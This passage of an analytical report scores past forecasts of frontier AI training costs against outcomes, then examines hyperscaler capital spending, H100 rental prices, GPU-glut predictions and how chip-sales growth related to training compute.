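| Lohn and Musser | January 2022 | Limits on budgets and chips | Compute stops doubling every 3.4 months by early 2025 | It did | Correct |
| Lohn and Musser | January 2022 | Scaling formula and cloud prices | $200 million for a GPT-4 100 times the size of GPT-3 | About $80 million at cloud prices, for the real GPT-4 | 2.5× too high |
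| Superforecasters | October 2022 | Current cost plus a modest increase | $35 million by end of 2024 | $130 million to $1.2 billion | 4–34× too low |
| Epoch AI | January 2023 | Trend adjusted by judgement | $380 million in 2025 | $500 million | 1.3× too low |
| Heim | 2023 | Trend | More than US GDP around the mid-2030s | Not yet due | – |
| Amodei | August 2023 | Knowledge of the industry | Over $1 billion in 2024 | $130 million to $1.2 billion | Up to 8× too high |
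| Amodei | August 2023 | Knowledge of the industry | Possibly $10 billion by 2025 | $500 million | 20× too high |
| Amodei | April 2024 | Knowledge of the industry | Up to $10 billion within two years | $500 million | 20× too high |
| Cottier and colleagues | 2024 | Trend of 2.4× a year | $1 billion by start of 2027 | $500 million | 2× too high, with four weeks left |

Cotra's forecast was good for one made five years ahead. Her figure was in 2020 dollars, so adjusting for inflation raises the error to a factor of about 2.5. But she was forecasting the cost of the most expensive training run of any kind, which she expected to be unreleased and to cost two to eight times as much as the largest released run. If a developer ran an unreleased experiment in 2025 that cost twice as much as Grok 4, her forecast was almost exact.

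Cotra's forecast was close on spending and on the price of computation, according to a scorecard by John Crox used in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* She was badly wrong about algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year when the actual figure was about 200%.

The superforecasters had two more years of data than Cotra and did much worse. OpenAI passed their $35 million forecast for the end of 2024 when it released GPT-4, less than five months after they stopped updating their forecasts. In their defence, outsiders didn't know that the frontier had moved, and $35 million was already ten times Epoch AI's highest estimate at the time, $3.27 million for Google's Minerva. But they also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years after 2024, or grow 9% a year.

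Lohn and Musser made the only forecast here that relied partly on a chip shortage. They calculated that if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026, or by May 2027 if compute per dollar doubled every two years. By the end of 2025, one run would need every data-centre GPU in the world for three years. They concluded that growth in compute had to slow, and it did, to about fivefold a year. The shortage probably wasn't the cause, since GPT-3 had already used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied in 2020. It would have been wrong to infer from their paper that costs would soon level off, because they kept growing about threefold a year.

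The accuracy of Amodei's forecast that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model" depends on what he meant by cost. Cottier and colleagues found that the purchase price of the hardware for frontier runs grew 2.5 times a year. Starting from GPT-4's $800 million, that trend reaches $10 billion in December 2025, so the forecast would be very good if he meant the price of a cluster but poor if he meant amortised cost. Their paraphrase of his 2024 statement, "up to ten billion-dollar training runs", is also ambiguous, since it could mean one run at $10 billion or ten at $1 billion.

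Heim meant his projection as a warning about where the trend led, and he thought developers would hit limits first. But it implies a testable growth rate. To rise from GPT-4's $40 million to a GDP of about $30 trillion by the middle of 2035, costs would have to grow threefold a year, as they did between GPT-4 and Grok 4.

### A trend is only as good as its starting point

Forecasters at different times would have drawn very different trends, even though the trend baseline looks strong in hindsight. The table extends each trend to July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4.

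| Trend and its source | Starting point | Growth per year | Cost in July 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute since 2012, Lohn and Musser, January 2022 | $450 million, end of 2021 | 11.5× | $2.35 trillion | 4,700× too high |
| All systems, Epoch AI, January 2023 | $3.27 million, mid-2022 | 3.1× | $100 million | 5× too low |
| Large-scale systems, Epoch AI, January 2023 | $80 million projected for 2030 | 1.6× | $10 million or less | At least 50× too low |
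| Epoch AI's rate as reported by Meyer, April 2024 | GPT-4, $40 million | 3× | $520 million | 1.03× too high |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4, $40 million | 2.4× | $310 million | 1.6× too low |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | GPT-4, $40 million | 3.5× | $740 million | 1.5× too high |

The forecast in the first row starts from a cost that no developer had paid, which Lohn and Musser used to show that the trend couldn't continue. The January 2023 trends started from published models and counted only chip costs, so they didn't reflect how much OpenAI had already spent.

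Forecasts that started from a reasonable cost for GPT-4 were accurate to within a factor of 1.6 at every plausible growth rate. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said only that GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million. Tripling $100 million each year gives $1.3 billion by July 2025, which is 2.6 times too high.

Ben Cottier's January 2023 forecast of $380 million was close because he adjusted his trends instead of simply extending one of them. He raised the level to correct for biases in the cost estimates, then lowered the growth rate, partly by intuition. His 90% interval ran from $55 million to $1.5 billion, so the close result was partly luck. He also expected costs to grow only 1.6 times a year after 2025, which will probably prove too low given how fast developers' compute bills are rising.

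### How much ten forecasts can show

Five of the scores above, and every row in the table of trends, depend on a single estimate of what Grok 4 cost to train. If it cost $1 billion, Cotra was exactly right and Cottier was 2.6 times too low. If it cost $250 million, Cotra was four times too high and Cottier was 1.5 times too high. Errors smaller than a factor of two therefore can't be used to rank the forecasters.

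The scores for late 2026 are even weaker because the highest known cost hasn't risen since July 2025. Cottier and colleagues' forecast, based on costs growing 2.4 times a year, was too low in July 2025 and is now too high. The change probably reflects missing disclosures rather than a halt in spending.

The list is also selective, because people remember forecasts that came from well-known authors or named a striking figure and forget the many vague or unremarkable ones. Amodei's round numbers are easy to quote, while most analysts who expected costs to level off never wrote down an amount and a date. A fair test would need forecasts collected before the outcomes were known. The only example here is the tournament in which 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each relevant question.

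### Capital spending, rents and the glut

Epoch AI's forecast of hyperscaler spending was the most accurate forecast of any market signal. In February 2026, Epoch AI extended past growth of about 70% a year to project that hyperscalers would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter. It later put the actual figure at $156.1 billion, so the projection was 0.6% too low.

This forecast was fairly easy because the quarter was already under way, companies had told investors their plans, and data centres under construction commit their owners to spending. Assuming no change from the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have given an error of only 10%.

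The same trend gives $770 billion for all of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, company statements and analysts pointed to slower growth. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* now gives $777 billion for the year, which must still be partly a forecast. The trend seems to have been more accurate than the analysts, or at least those who expected about $700 billion in the spring.

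Although the totals agree, the growth rates differ. Vanguard's figures start from $416 billion in 2025, so they imply a rise of 87%. Companies define capital spending differently, and some leave out finance leases, so Epoch AI built its own measure, which also includes Oracle, from regulatory filings. *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (Goldman, 2026) reported more than $130 billion for the other four companies in the first quarter of 2026. A forecaster who mixed the two definitions could make an error many times larger than 0.6%.

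Forecasts of rental prices did much worse. Most people in the industry expected Nvidia's Blackwell chips to push down the rent for older H100s, but the one-year rental price rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. The trend baseline failed here too. Extending the previous year's decline would have put the March price at about $1.58 an hour, but it was $2.35, 1.5 times as high.

*Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market* (2026), published by a company that arranges loans for buying GPUs, explains the mistake. Hyperscalers had reserved Blackwell production through mid-2026, and other buyers faced waits of 12 to 18 months, so the new chips didn't reach most customers renting H100s. At the same time, AI agents that run for hours were increasing demand. The publisher benefits when people believe GPUs hold their value, but the rise in SemiAnalysis' one-year index supports its account.

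Predictions of a lasting GPU glut are harder to score because they seldom included a date or a price. After the DeepSeek episode, Trask argued in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* that demand forecasts confused wasted computation with real need. Even if that is true, a glut may not follow, since developers can use whatever they save to train larger models.

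Anyone who predicted that the surplus of 2024 and 2025 would last was wrong by February 2026, when on-demand capacity sold out. Predicting the surplus correctly would still have done little to help forecast training costs, because xAI trained Grok 4 while rents were falling.

### What perfect knowledge of a signal would have been worth

A hypothetical forecaster in March 2023 knows GPT-4's training cost and exactly how one signal will change by July 2025. The forecaster assumes that the cost of the largest training run will change in the same proportion.

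| Signal | Change, March 2023 to July 2025 | Implied cost of largest run | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year H100 rent | 0.64× | $26 million | About 20× too low |
| Hyperscaler capital spending | 3.4× | $140 million | 3.6× too low |
| Spending on AI chips | 12× | $480 million | 1.04× too low |
| Trend of 3× a year | 13× | $520 million | 1.03× too high |

The forecast would have been far too low even with perfect knowledge of capital spending. The money went to many things besides training frontier models, and frontier developers increased their share of the world's compute. So Epoch AI's accurate forecast of capital spending is weak evidence of whether anyone can forecast training costs.

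Chip spending forecast training costs as well as the trend did. The 12× figure comes from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates and assumes steady growth between mid-2024 and the end of 2025. It excludes buildings and most of the hyperscalers' ordinary business, so it is closer to what developers buy. But the match may be a coincidence. Developers train on chips they bought months earlier, so a proper comparison would use purchases from before each run. The estimates don't go back far enough to do this for GPT-4.

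Real forecasters also don't know a signal's future value. In mid-2024, they could have seen that chip spending had grown 7.1-fold in five quarters, or 4.8 times a year. If they had assumed that training costs would grow at that rate, they would have predicted $1.6 billion for July 2025, about three times the actual cost. The tripling rate had been published by April 2024, and they could have used it without any further data.

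### Did training slow down when chip sales did?

A signal is most useful if it predicts when costs will depart from their trend, and past chip sales offer one test of whether sales can do this. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. If sales determine the size of training runs, the growth in their size should have sped up after 2023 and then slowed.

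Three record-setting models allow a rough comparison. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, according to Lohn and Musser, or about 3.1×10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* implies about 2×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates about 5×10^26 FLOP for Grok 4.

| Growth per year | GPT-3 to GPT-4 (2020–2023) | GPT-4 to Grok 4 (2023–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.4× | 4.0× |
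| Training cost | 3.1× | 3.0× |

The cost figure for the first period compares hardware costs over each model's whole development, while the figure for the second compares the costs of final training runs. Neither row shows anything like the surge in chip sales or the drop that followed.

This result is sensitive to the compute estimate for GPT-4, because that model marks the end of one period and the start of the next. If GPT-4 used twice the estimated compute, growth would have fallen from 5.7 times a year to 3.0. If it used half, growth would have risen from 3.5 to 5.4. Epoch AI considers its estimate uncertain by far more than a factor of two.

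Epoch AI fits a single growth rate of 5 times a year to training compute since 2020. Fitting one rate to the whole period uses more models, but it can hide changes in growth within that period. For example, Epoch AI's figure for growth in total chip capacity since 2022, about 3.3 times a year, does not show the change in growth between 2023 and 2024.

The delay between chip sales and model releases makes the test even harder. Installing chips takes about a quarter, a long training run takes three to six months, and preparing the release takes more time. Slower growth in sales from the start of 2024 should therefore have affected models released from about the beginning of 2025, but Epoch AI notes that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

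The delay also lengthens as spending grows. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long developers need to obtain more compute:

| Compute investment | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy GPUs | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
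| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |

GPT-4's $800 million cluster falls in the second row, and today's largest clusters fall in the last row. A forecaster who measured the delay on older models would therefore expect today's investment to take effect sooner than it will.

Developers also train on all the chips they have, not just the newest ones, so a slowdown in sales growth affects their total computing power gradually. In a simple model where the computing power sold grows sixfold a year until the end of 2023 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards, the total stock grows 3.9-fold in 2024, 2.9-fold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in 2026. The last two figures are close to Epoch AI's estimates for the actual stock, which are about 3-fold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. So the slowdown in sales growth did reach the world's stock of chips, but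 it took about two years.

It did not noticeably affect OpenAI, whose computing power kept growing about fourfold a year as its share of the world's chips rose. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The slowdown may not be over. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in chip sales has fallen further since 2024, though the change isn't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

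If growth in training compute fell from 5 times a year to 2.5, the largest run would be half its expected size after one year and a quarter after two. Epoch AI's "confident" estimates are accurate to within a factor of 3, so a forecaster could detect the slowdown from one of them after about 19 months. With a "likely" estimate, accurate to within a factor of 10, the wait would be more than three years. Counting from the start of 2025, a confident estimate of the largest run could have shown by August 2026 whether growth had slowed this much, but developers haven't disclosed enough about their recent models for outsiders to make one.
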